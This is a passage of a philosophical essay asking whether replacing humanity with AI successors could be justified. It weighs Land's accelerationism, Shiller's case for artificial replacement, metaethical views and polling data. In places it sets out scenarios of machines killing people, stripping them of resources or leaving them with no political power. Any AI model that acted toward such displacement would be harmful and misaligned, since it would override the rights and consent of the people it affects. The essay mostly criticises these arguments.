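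Scheffler's reason for wanting humans to survive would still partly apply if machines replaced us. A mathematician might not mind if only machines were left to read her proofs, provided they enjoyed them. A scientist working on cancer would mind, because machines don't get cancer, and so would a man who hoped somebody would go on cooking his grandmother's soup. How much of human life would still have a point depends on whether the machines took an interest in it.

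Frick's reason becomes harder to apply because machines could also have nearly everything he admires in humanity. If those capacities are all that matters, a civilization of machines that had them could preserve that value without us. To object, Frick would have to say that humanity matters as the particular thing it is, with its own history, which is close to Cohen's view.

Cohen's reason is the strongest because it already assumes that the replacement would be better, so it would apply even to Faggella's "worthy successor". But Cohen never said how much better a replacement has to be to justify the exchange, so someone who expected the machines' lives to be a thousand times better than ours could accept his principle and still favour the exchange. That person would also have to explain why the machines must replace us, since none of these reasons counts against creating happy machines alongside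 us.

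## Can a consistent accelerationist be shown to be wrong?

People who want humans to survive give reasons that appeal to things they already care about, such as future generations or other people. Someone who cared about none of these could listen to every reason and not be persuaded.

Imagine a woman called Iris who values only the growth of intelligence. She has no false factual beliefs. She knows that future machines may feel nothing, that governments might stop techno-capital, and that the laws of thermodynamics don't favour her goal. Her preferences aren't circular, and she has an exact definition of intelligence, which Land never settled on. If killing everyone on Earth would make the most intelligent mind slightly more intelligent, she would favour it and wouldn't mind dying too. Objections to Land's arguments don't affect her position, because she doesn't use those arguments. It is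 hard to say what mistake she is making, if any.

Philosophers have invented characters to test whether a consistent person can be shown to be wrong. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer, and Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Sharon Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics" in a 2009 paper.

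Being consistent is harder than it sounds. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street's 2009 paper, distinguishes two versions of Parfit's man. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having booked an agonizing operation for that day. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, repeats her point that his earlier and later selves would in effect be at war. To avoid this conflict, Iris has to approve of the machines even while they are using up her air.

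Pain is another difficulty for Iris. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) suggests that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it feels, without reflecting, that the sensation should stop. If so, Iris would care about something besides intelligence whenever she had a toothache. She would have to disown that feeling and regard the toothache as bad only because it interrupted her work. Few people could keep this up, but a machine that felt no pain might not have this difficulty.

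### If there are facts about value

A moral realist believes that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Street's example is the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. Whether the claim is true depends on what Hitler valued, but realists hold that it would still be true if he and everyone else approved of his values.

Parfit defended a view of this kind in *On What Matters* (2011). He thought the nature of agony gives people a reason to avoid it, whatever they want. A critic who agrees can say that even if Iris knows everything about physics and economics, she has missed the fact that eight billion deaths count against her plan.

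Many critics would like to say this, but they would then have to explain what such facts are and how anyone discovers them. Parfit thought these facts were not part of the natural world and caused nothing to happen, so no instrument could detect them. *Of Machines and Monkeys* holds instead that anyone who wants a purpose above nature has to believe in God. Pollack adds, fairly, that Land can't know that a search for purposes outside nature will fail, but refuting Iris requires the search to succeed.

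The facts might also favour Iris. Moral realism is only the claim that there are facts about value, and one of them could be that the growth of intelligence matters more than anything else. Critics usually try to rule this out by appealing to intuitions about suffering and death that Iris doesn't share. Parfit hoped that people thinking in ideal conditions would agree, but he admitted that if they still disagreed deeply, it would be hard to believe that we can recognise moral truths at all. A realist can reply that Iris is like a colour-blind person, whose failure to see red is no evidence that red things don't exist. But colour-blind people can use instruments to check what others tell them, and Iris has no similar way to check claims about value.

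### If reasoning commits her to valuing people

Korsgaard tries to refute people like Iris without relying on facts of this kind. She is a Kantian constructivist, which means that she thinks moral truths follow from commitments that anyone who acts for reasons already has. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason treats some goal as worth pursuing.
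2. Goals are worth pursuing only because a reasoning being has considered and endorsed them.
3. So anyone who acts must value her own ability to choose goals for reasons.
4. That ability is just as valuable in others as it is in her.
5. So she must value every being who has it.

If this argument works, no accelerationist can be consistent. Pursuing anything at all would commit Iris to valuing the people she is willing to sacrifice.

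The accelerationist could reject the second step and say that the growth of intelligence is worth pursuing whether or not anybody endorses it. But she would then be a realist, and would have to explain how she knows this. The fourth step is easier to resist. Gibbard used his Caligula against Korsgaard's argument, because Caligula can value his own power of choice, which helps him torment people, and see no value in his victims' power of choice. Korsgaard replies that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private. When a victim cries out "How would you like it?", the tormentor can't hear her words as mere noise. That is true of nearly everyone, but a man who understands the question and ignores it seems callous rather than inconsistent.

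In conversation with Land, Lê makes a similarly structured argument for the other side. He says that anyone who pursues a goal has to use means and find out through competition which work best. He concludes that capitalism, in which means become the end, is necessary for pursuing any goal. Land agrees with most of this. But, as the example of oxygen showed, needing something to reach a goal doesn't make it the goal. Korsgaard's argument is better on this point because she claims that choosing a goal gives it worth, not just that choosing helps us reach it.

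Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument rules out Iris's massacre but gives no reason to prefer a future with humans to one with rational machines. Kant argued that we must value "humanity", but he used the word to mean the ability to set goals and judge reasons. A machine with this ability would have the same protection as a person, so it would be as wrong for people to delete it for convenience as for it to kill them for their land.

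### If values depend on the person who has them

Street is also a constructivist, but a Humean one, after David Hume, the philosopher who traced morality to human feeling. She thinks that what someone has reason to do depends on what they would value after testing each of their values against the others and against the facts. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. People can still be wrong about their own reasons. In Street's example, a man who thinks he should treat members of some other group worse than his own is mistaken if he would give up this belief after thinking it through.

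Iris has already thought everything through, so a Humean has to say that she makes no mistake. Street accepts the same conclusion about Caligula, who on her view has good reason to torture people. This conclusion is hard to accept, and many philosophers reject Humean constructivism because of it.

A Humean can still criticise nearly every real accelerationist. A programmer might say that only intelligence matters, yet sit up all night with a feverish child. If he noticed the conflict, he would almost certainly give up the slogan rather than stop caring about the child. On Street's view, he is wrong by his own standards about what he has reason to do.

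### If there are no moral facts

Expressivists think that calling something wrong expresses an attitude rather than describing a fact. Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, argues that expressivists can still say almost everything a realist says. A woman who hates cruelty to dogs also hates the thought of a society where everyone enjoys it, so she can sincerely say that cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved. She can likewise say that Iris is wrong and would still be wrong if the whole world agreed with Iris. Gibbard, also an expressivist, compares such judgments to plans. Calling Iris's choice wrong is roughly planning not to make it, even in the case where one has her values.

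The expressivist can therefore condemn Iris without a proof that she must accept. But Iris can condemn the expressivist in the same terms, and nothing outside their attitudes settles which of them is right. Blackburn would say that it makes no sense to look for something outside them, and that we judge people by thinking about what they do. Expressivists also find it hard to explain how a sentence like "If killing everyone is wrong, then helping to do it is wrong" can be part of a valid argument, because someone who says it hasn't expressed disapproval of anything. Expressivists have proposed several solutions, but none has won general agreement.

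In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie agreed with realists that moral claims are meant to state facts that bind everyone, but he thought that no such facts exist. This is called an error theory because it implies that ordinary moral claims are all mistaken, including the claim that Iris is morally wrong.

But on this view nobody can truthfully say that the growth of intelligence is objectively good, either. *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), Lê's article on Negarestani, calls Land's philosophy nihilistic and says that it confronts us with an extinction that our concepts of reason cannot reach beyond. If so, neither our reasons for praising what comes afterwards nor our reasons for fearing it can reach that far. A critic who used Mackie against Land would also have to stop saying that murder is objectively wrong, which is a lot to give up. Mackie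 himself still saw a use for moral rules, and he spent much of his book on which ones would help people live together.

### Does evolution discredit human values?

Land dismisses most human values as monkey business. He argues that we evolved them because they helped our ancestors breed, so they have no authority over anything more intelligent than us.

Street makes a much more careful argument from the same starting point. All over the world, people think they should protect their children and return favours. Hardly anyone thinks a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. Natural selection explains this well, since people with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also help others who have groomed them. If humans had evolved more like lions, Street suggests, men might often have felt they should kill other men's children, and women might not have resented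 them for it.

She then asks realists how the values that evolution gave us are connected to the facts about value. If there is no connection, our values would match those facts only by remarkable luck, just as a boat pushed about by the wind would reach its owner's destination only by luck. Thinking harder doesn't help, because people can only judge some of their values by others. If nearly all of them are mistaken, the values we use to correct the rest are probably mistaken too.

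Now suppose there is a connection. Parfit proposed one in correspondence with Street. He thought humans may have evolved "our ability to respond to reasons and to rational requirements", just as cheetahs evolved to be fast. Street replies that biologists don't need this idea. A Venus flytrap closes on an insect without recognising any truth about insects, and a person who feels that she ought to return favours gets the benefits of cooperation whether or not the feeling is correct. This explanation is simpler than Parfit's, and it also explains why we have the values we do and not others.

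If evolution had no connection to the truth about value, a realist would need luck to explain why our values are mostly right. Suppose evolution settled twenty independent yes-or-no questions about value, and each answer had an even chance of being right. The chance of getting at least fifteen right would be about 2%. But questions about value aren't independent. If pain is bad, then burns, broken legs and toothache are all bad, so one lucky answer could make many others right.

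Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realists by considering what follows if a single claim about value is true, and what follows if it is false. With pain as the example, the argument might be that if pain is bad, creatures who evolved to avoid it already have many correct values, and if it isn't, realists should accept that people are wrong about a great deal. Skarsaune concludes that either way, Street's dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about moral knowledge. This seems right as a defence, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the claim is true.

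### The same test for intelligence

If selection discredits the love of children, it also discredits the love of intelligence. Curiosity helped our ancestors to find food and outwit rivals, and people who admire cleverness are using brains that evolved for those tasks. Land can't avoid this problem by leaving the judgment to machines. Street says that a dilemma like hers arises for any cause, not only natural selection, that has shaped someone's values extensively and can explain them without reference to moral facts. A machine's values will also have causes, such as its training or its success against competitors. A superintelligence that wanted to correct those values would have to start from the values it had, so Street's point about contaminated tools applies to it too.

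Land could answer that intelligence is different because evolution favored people who got things right. Street agrees about ordinary facts. Our ancestors needed true beliefs about cliffs and predators to survive, so evolution gives us some reason to trust our intelligence about such things. But evolution gives us no similar reason to think that intelligence is the only thing worth having, because our ancestors' survival didn't depend on valuing intelligence as an end in itself.

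Another defence for Land comes from a common objection to Street. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard seminar, explains that if her argument defeats realism about what people have reason to do, it also seems to defeat realism about what they have reason to believe. Many philosophers find that absurd. (Street thinks her argument does extend this far, though she doesn't defend the claim in her 2006 paper.) Land might say that standards of good thinking must therefore have a special authority, since nobody can argue without them. But these standards require us to follow the evidence, and someone can do that perfectly without having a duty to create a more intelligent thinker.

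"Before life began, nothing was valuable," Street writes, and things became valuable because living creatures began to value them. On her view, a value's evolutionary origin is no objection to it. So her argument doesn't help Land, whether or not he accepts realism about value. If there are independent facts about value, an evolutionary origin casts doubt on the love of intelligence as much as on the love of children, and if there are no such facts, it gives us no reason to reject either.

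### Does it need authority if it will win?

Land could also admit that the will-to-think, or drive to become more intelligent, has no moral authority, and reply that it doesn't need any because it will win. On this view, machines with this drive will outlast everyone without it, including the philosophers who object.

Hume described the problem with this kind of reply in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He noticed that writers on morality would say what is the case and then, without explanation, start saying what ought to be. A conclusion about what ought to happen needs at least one premise about what is good or right. "Intelligence will win" supports "we should help it to win" only if we add something like "we should help whatever is going to win".

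Hardly anyone believes this additional premise. A football supporter can be certain that her team will lose on Saturday and still want it to win. The premise would also make people's values depend on the latest forecast. Suppose Iris's cousin supports techno-capital only because he thinks it will win. If a new treaty on AI reduced the chance of this from 90% to 40%, he would have to change sides, then change back if the treaty collapsed, and nobody would call that a commitment to intelligence.

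A word can also hide the missing premise. In *Templexity*, a short book on time travel and Shanghai, Land treats commercial selection as the source of an improvement that is absolute but obscure. "Improvement" normally means a change for the better, so the word carries a value judgment even when the sentence looks like a description. In Triple Ampersand, Negarestani objects that if people can't in principle tell what makes a change an improvement, they can't defend it as one and can only obey it.

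Once Land retreats to the claim that intelligence will win, he can no longer say that people who resist are making a mistake, only that they will lose. He also has to let the evidence decide whether he is right, and he isn't always confident in the prediction. He told Lê that it is "in some sense deluded" to believe that whatever makes sense must eventually happen. He was referring to libertarians who expected free markets to triumph because nothing else was rational. Even if winning did confer authority, people who permanently restrained techno-capital would have that authority too.

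Hume's point applies to Land's critics as well. The fact that nearly everyone wants humanity to survive doesn't prove that it ought to. To reach that conclusion, critics need a premise about what matters, and the disagreement about moral realism is partly about where such premises come from.

### Refuting, persuading and opposing

Whether Iris is wrong is a separate question from what to do about her, though the two are easy to confuse. To refute her values, a critic would have to show that she makes a mistake by a standard that applies to her whether or not she accepts it. Parfit and Korsgaard think such standards exist, but neither has an argument that she would have to find convincing. Street thinks that no such standard applies to someone as consistent as Iris.

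Persuading Iris is different from showing that she is wrong. In *A Christmas Carol*, the ghosts make Scrooge care about people again by showing him his lonely childhood, his clerk's sick son and his own neglected grave, not by catching him in a contradiction. Iris might change in a similar way if she spent a year looking after a small child. But that wouldn't prove that she had been wrong, since a drug could also make her love children, or make a loving father think as she does now. Persuasion can also fail when the argument is sound, as it may when someone tries to talk a friend out of a bad marriage.

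People can be justified in opposing Iris without proving that her values are incoherent or persuading her to give them up. A judge can sentence a contract killer who has consistent values and no remorse, as long as there is good reason to protect his future victims. What counts as a good reason depends on one's view of ethics, but nearly all views allow for some. A realist can point to the harm itself, and a Kantian to what rational beings owe one another. A Humean can say that our own values give us reasons to stop Iris even if hers give her reasons to carry on. An error theorist can't call it morally right to stop her, but he can still want to live and act to protect himself.

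Iris could describe her opposition to us in the same way, since we are also misaligned with her. But this symmetry isn't a reason for us to be neutral, because neutrality would also need a justification.

How far people may go in opposing Iris depends on what she does. If she only writes essays in praise of a world without people, the right response is to write better essays. Most of her readers will have children, friends or pets, so essays that don't persuade Iris can still show these readers that they disagree with her. If she starts building the machine, people have good reason to stop her, even if they haven't found an answer to her philosophy.

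## Would it be wrong to replace humanity even if the result were good?

Iris is easy to oppose because she would kill everyone to make one mind slightly more intelligent. It is harder to oppose someone who wants to replace us with machines that would live happier and kinder lives than ours, especially if he is right about them. Replacing us could still be wrong, because judging an outcome is different from judging the act that brings it about. A surgeon who kills a healthy visitor and uses his organs to save five patients is a murderer, even though four more people survive than would have otherwise.

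### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The strongest argument for replacement doesn't involve killing anyone. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out our faults, such as cruelty, self-defeating desires and bodies that wear out. He then argues roughly like this:

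1. It would be wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice also changed who was born.
2. We have no good reason to treat benefits to future generations differently from harms.
3. So if we can make future generations much better off at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who they are.
4. Well-designed artificial creatures would have much better lives than humans and would use resources more efficiently.
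5. So we should bring about our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

Shiller supports the second step with an example from climate change. If a government keeps burning coal, different people will meet and have different children. A woman born in 2150 can't complain that the coal made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed. Shiller infers that the real objection to burning coal is that it leads to a worse-off population when a better-off one was possible. That objection applies equally to anyone who passes up the chance of a happier population of machines.

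Burning the coal could instead be wrong because nobody had the right to leave the woman a flooded town and failing harvests, even if she owes her existence to the people who did it. A human born in 2150 into a decent life has no similar complaint just because a machine could have had a better life. Someone who explains the wrong this way can accept Shiller's first step and reject his third.

The word "comparatively" is also a problem. Raising children is one of the most important things in many people's lives, and giving it up looks like a small sacrifice only beside the perpetual utopia that Shiller thinks may be possible. Almost any sacrifice would look small beside that, but Shiller doesn't want to demand every sacrifice. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each generation could simply be much smaller than the last. He allows that people may have a right to decide for themselves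 whether to have children, and concludes only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do".

Shiller also answers several objections. If struggle and imperfection make a life better, he says, designers can include the right amount of both. He argues that improving human beings instead would mean repairing bodies that evolution didn't make easy to repair, and that the improved humans would still need food and land. Some readers may value human beings for adding to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could vary much more than we do, and that a few small human communities could remain. But if they did, humanity would not be extinct, and his argument would support the much less alarming conclusion that there should be fewer humans.

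### If someone kills everyone

Shiller's restrictions matter because people could disappear in very different ways. The most obvious is that machines, or people using them, kill everyone. Each victim would then have a complaint, however good the replacements were, because each had a right not to be killed. Perhaps people can consent to their own deaths, but even if 99% of the world voted for extinction, 80 million people would not have agreed to die.

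The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a general account of such complaints in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his contractualist view, an act is wrong if it breaks the principles for living together that no one could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we ask what each person could say against it on their own behalf, then compare these objections one at a time instead of adding them up. If a principle allowed killing people to make room for better successors, each victim could object to losing their life. If we rejected the principle and never built the successors, nobody would exist to complain of having missed out. Killing everyone is therefore wrong by this test, however happy the successors would be.

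### If people lose everything legally

Now suppose nobody kills anyone. Machines do all the paid work, so people have no wages. To buy food, they sell their land and shares to the machines' owners, or eventually to the machines themselves. Every sale is legal, but people end up like the slower lineage in the earlier example, with 10 units of resources when they need 50.

A strict libertarian might say that this wrongs nobody, but people have starved before without anyone breaking the law. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had almost as much food in 1943 as in the years before, but the price of rice had risen far beyond what farm labourers earned. Some of them died in front of well-stocked shops while the police protected the shopkeepers' property.

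Scanlon's test explains why respecting property isn't enough. People who are about to starve could reasonably reject a principle that lets owners keep everything they can buy. The owners would lose much less by giving up the missing 40 units, which are about 4% of the 990 that the faster lineage holds. The starving can complain to the machines if the machines can understand reasons. Otherwise, their complaint is against the people who set up the system or could have changed it.

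Even if the owners hand over the 4% and everyone lives comfortably, people could still lose all influence over the laws they live under, as they do in gradual disempowerment. Good results alone don't give a government the right to rule. Most political philosophers think this right depends at least partly on whether the people it governs can hold it to account. Accepting each step along the way doesn't amount to consenting to the result, just as a man who buys his books online hasn't agreed to the closure of every bookshop in his town. Someone can let an AI do her taxes without agreeing to let AIs write the tax code.

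### If nobody has children

Finally, suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and machines look after the last people until they die. Nobody takes anything from these people, and they keep the right to vote.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, considers what could make extinction wrong in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She discusses four possible reasons:

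- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilization.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

She argues that a contractualist can use only the last two. People who are never born can't object to anything, and the loss of civilization isn't in itself a loss to any particular person. (If machines carried on our science and music, some of civilization wouldn't be lost anyway.)

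If everyone willingly has no children, the remaining reasons against replacing humanity are weak, because nobody dies early. The last people might be lonely, or feel, as Scheffler predicts, that their work had lost its point, but they would have chosen this. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher suggests that machines could help with this loss of meaning by providing a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after ours. This might comfort a composer who wants future listeners more than a woman who had wanted grandchildren.

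In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and dispute the assumption that merely possible people have no claim to exist. If they are right, a childless generation may wrong the children it could have had. But possible machines would then seem to have claims too, and there could be far more of them, so the argument is risky for anyone who wants humans to survive.

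Kulveit objects more broadly. He says that most people want their children to inherit the future, that overriding this wish would mainly take force or trickery, and that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might come later. He also says it would betray the generations who struggled to get us here. This last point is weak, since hardly anyone thinks a woman wrongs her great-grandmother by not having children.

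The point about later generations depends on speed. If everyone alive today refuses to have children, nobody can reverse the decision a century from now. A gradual decline leaves more time to reconsider. In 2023, South Korea's fertility rate was about 0.72 children per woman, roughly a third of what a population needs to replace itself. If the whole world had that rate, 8 billion people would shrink to a few in about twenty generations, or 600 years. Each generation could decide whether to continue the decline, although people born near the end might fairly complain that earlier generations had left them a nearly empty world.

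Kulveit has a stronger argument about force and trickery, because a unanimous free choice is almost impossible. If each of a billion couples had only a one in a million chance of wanting a child, about a thousand would still want one. Someone determined to end humanity would have to stop them, which would violate their rights. A choice can also be less free than it looks. Couples who have no children because they can't afford a home may be losing their livelihood in the way described above, and a company might design artificial companions to make people lose interest in one another.

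If the choice really were free and unanimous, most of these objections would fail, but something valuable might still end. In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns answers Shiller by defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends when machines replace us, even if they can do everything we can. She draws on Williams's point that it can matter to us that humans are the ones doing these things. She also says that, on her account, intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. That seems too strong if it is a judgment about the whole outcome. A dying woman who knew she was the last human could sensibly hope to leave happy machines behind rather than bare rock.

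Finneron-Burns's two papers are consistent, since something people value can end without anyone wronging anyone else. Scanlon didn't think what we owe to each other was the whole of morality. Someone who accepts Frick's or Cohen's reasons for preserving humanity can therefore think the childless ending would be a terrible loss, and try to talk people out of it, without accusing them of violating anybody's rights.

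### Could enough future good outweigh rights?

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could reply that any right gives way when enough is at stake. On the total view, which counts only the sum of everyone's welfare, the welfare of a trillion contented machines would far outweigh what people alive today would lose by being killed. Someone who holds this view should therefore favour the killing even if it gained the machines only one extra generation.

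Many people who believe in rights would agree that rights have limits. They might reluctantly kill one innocent man if that were the only way to save a million others. Far fewer would kill him so that a million new people could come into existence. If we refuse to kill him in the first case, a million people die who had as much right to live as he did, but if we refuse in the second, no one dies. Replacing humanity by force resembles the second case, so even someone who thinks a catastrophe can justify violating rights can consistently reject it. A strict consequentialist will say that the two killings are equally justified if they produce the same welfare, which most people would consider a reason to doubt strict consequentialism.

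Even a strict consequentialist has a good reason to wait before replacing humanity. Suppose the machines' civilization would last a billion years at a steady size. Letting everyone now alive die naturally would take about a century, or one ten-millionth of that time. Studying the machines during that century could reveal that replacing humanity would be a disastrous mistake, for instance because the machines feel nothing. If there is more than a one in ten million chance that this study would save the whole value of the future, waiting has the better expected result. This gives a consequentialist a reason to let people alive today live out their lives, but no reason to want more humans after them.

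### What conscious machines would be owed

The machines might also have claims, and Scanlon's test can include them if they already exist and are conscious. Those that can weigh reasons could reject a principle that let people delete them at will, just as people could reject one that let machines starve them. Neither side could reasonably demand everything, so the principles that pass the test would probably require them to share.

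On Scanlon's view, unbuilt machines don't have these claims, any more than unconceived children do. So their interests can't be a reason to clear people out of the way before building them. It would also be unfair to build them first and then use their needs to justify displacing people. If a couple adopted thirty children and told their neighbours to move out because the children needed bedrooms, the need would be real, but the couple would be responsible for meeting it. Likewise, a company that wants to create a trillion conscious minds should work out how to provide for them without taking what other people need.

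Giving machines political rights is also difficult. If each machine had one vote and could copy itself a million times overnight, whoever copied fastest would win every election. Conscious machines could still have a strong right not to suffer even if each new copy did not gain an equal share of political power.

### What the public thinks

Polls give some idea of whether people would agree to such a future. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a survey in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans, chosen to represent the country's adults, about futures that AI companies hope for. The results, in Teslo's summary, include:

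| Opinion | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

The question closest to replacement is about living in a world run by superintelligent AI, but people are still alive in that world. Random error in a sample of this size is only about two percentage points, and the wording and the pollster's aims can affect the results more. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology-policy think tank ITIF criticises an earlier Blue Rose report on AI as Democratic Party messaging, pointing out that the report's last slide identified which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". That is a reason to look for other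 polls, though it doesn't show that the new figures are wrong.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey by another team, similarly reports that Americans still prefer humans to make consequential decisions, even though 72% of US adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured fear rather than acceptance, and found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In a 2023 survey described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", but their agreement doesn't show whether they feared or welcomed that outcome. Respondents also tended to support basic protections for sentient AIs but not stronger measures, such as joining demonstrations against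 their mistreatment. This is compatible with the Blue Rose poll, in which 72% opposed legal rights, because people can want to protect an animal or an AI from cruelty without wanting it to own property.

Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Respondents thought the gains should be shared broadly and equally, which is roughly what starving people could demand under Scanlon's test.

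These results don't show whether a world of machines would be good. If most people thought the machines would be miserable, they could be mistaken. But public opinion does affect whether replacement would be legitimate, because a decision about everyone's future needs some authority from the people it affects. A council may be right that a new reservoir would be best for a valley, but it still can't flood the farms without asking anyone. Surveys are only weak evidence of consent, however, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If future polls showed wide support for replacement, it would also matter whether people had reached that view themselves or chatbots had talked them into it. Even then, no majority could authorise killing the people who disagreed.

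### Pope Leo's objection

Pope Leo XIV objects to new forms of dehumanization in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter on Catholic teaching. In a passage that Vox quotes, he says that when AI threatens human dignity, people have "the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". The Church teaches that people have this dignity because God made them in his image, so it doesn't depend on how intelligent, happy or useful they are. If so, nobody could justify discarding people on the grounds that machines would be more intelligent, happier or more useful.

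Vox's Sigal Samuel finds the Pope's answer insufficient because "human" has never been a fixed category. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are now changing how we pay attention. This is a good argument against forbidding all changes to the species, but it has less force against an objection to replacement, because farming changed humans without replacing them.

A reader who doesn't believe in God may want another foundation for human dignity. The duty to remain human also doesn't obviously rule out the childless ending, because the Church honours nuns and monks who have no children, so it can't think everyone has a duty to reproduce. But the idea of dignity challenges the way Shiller compares lives. He asks whether the land and energy that keep a person alive could support something better, and on the Pope's view nobody should have to pass that test.
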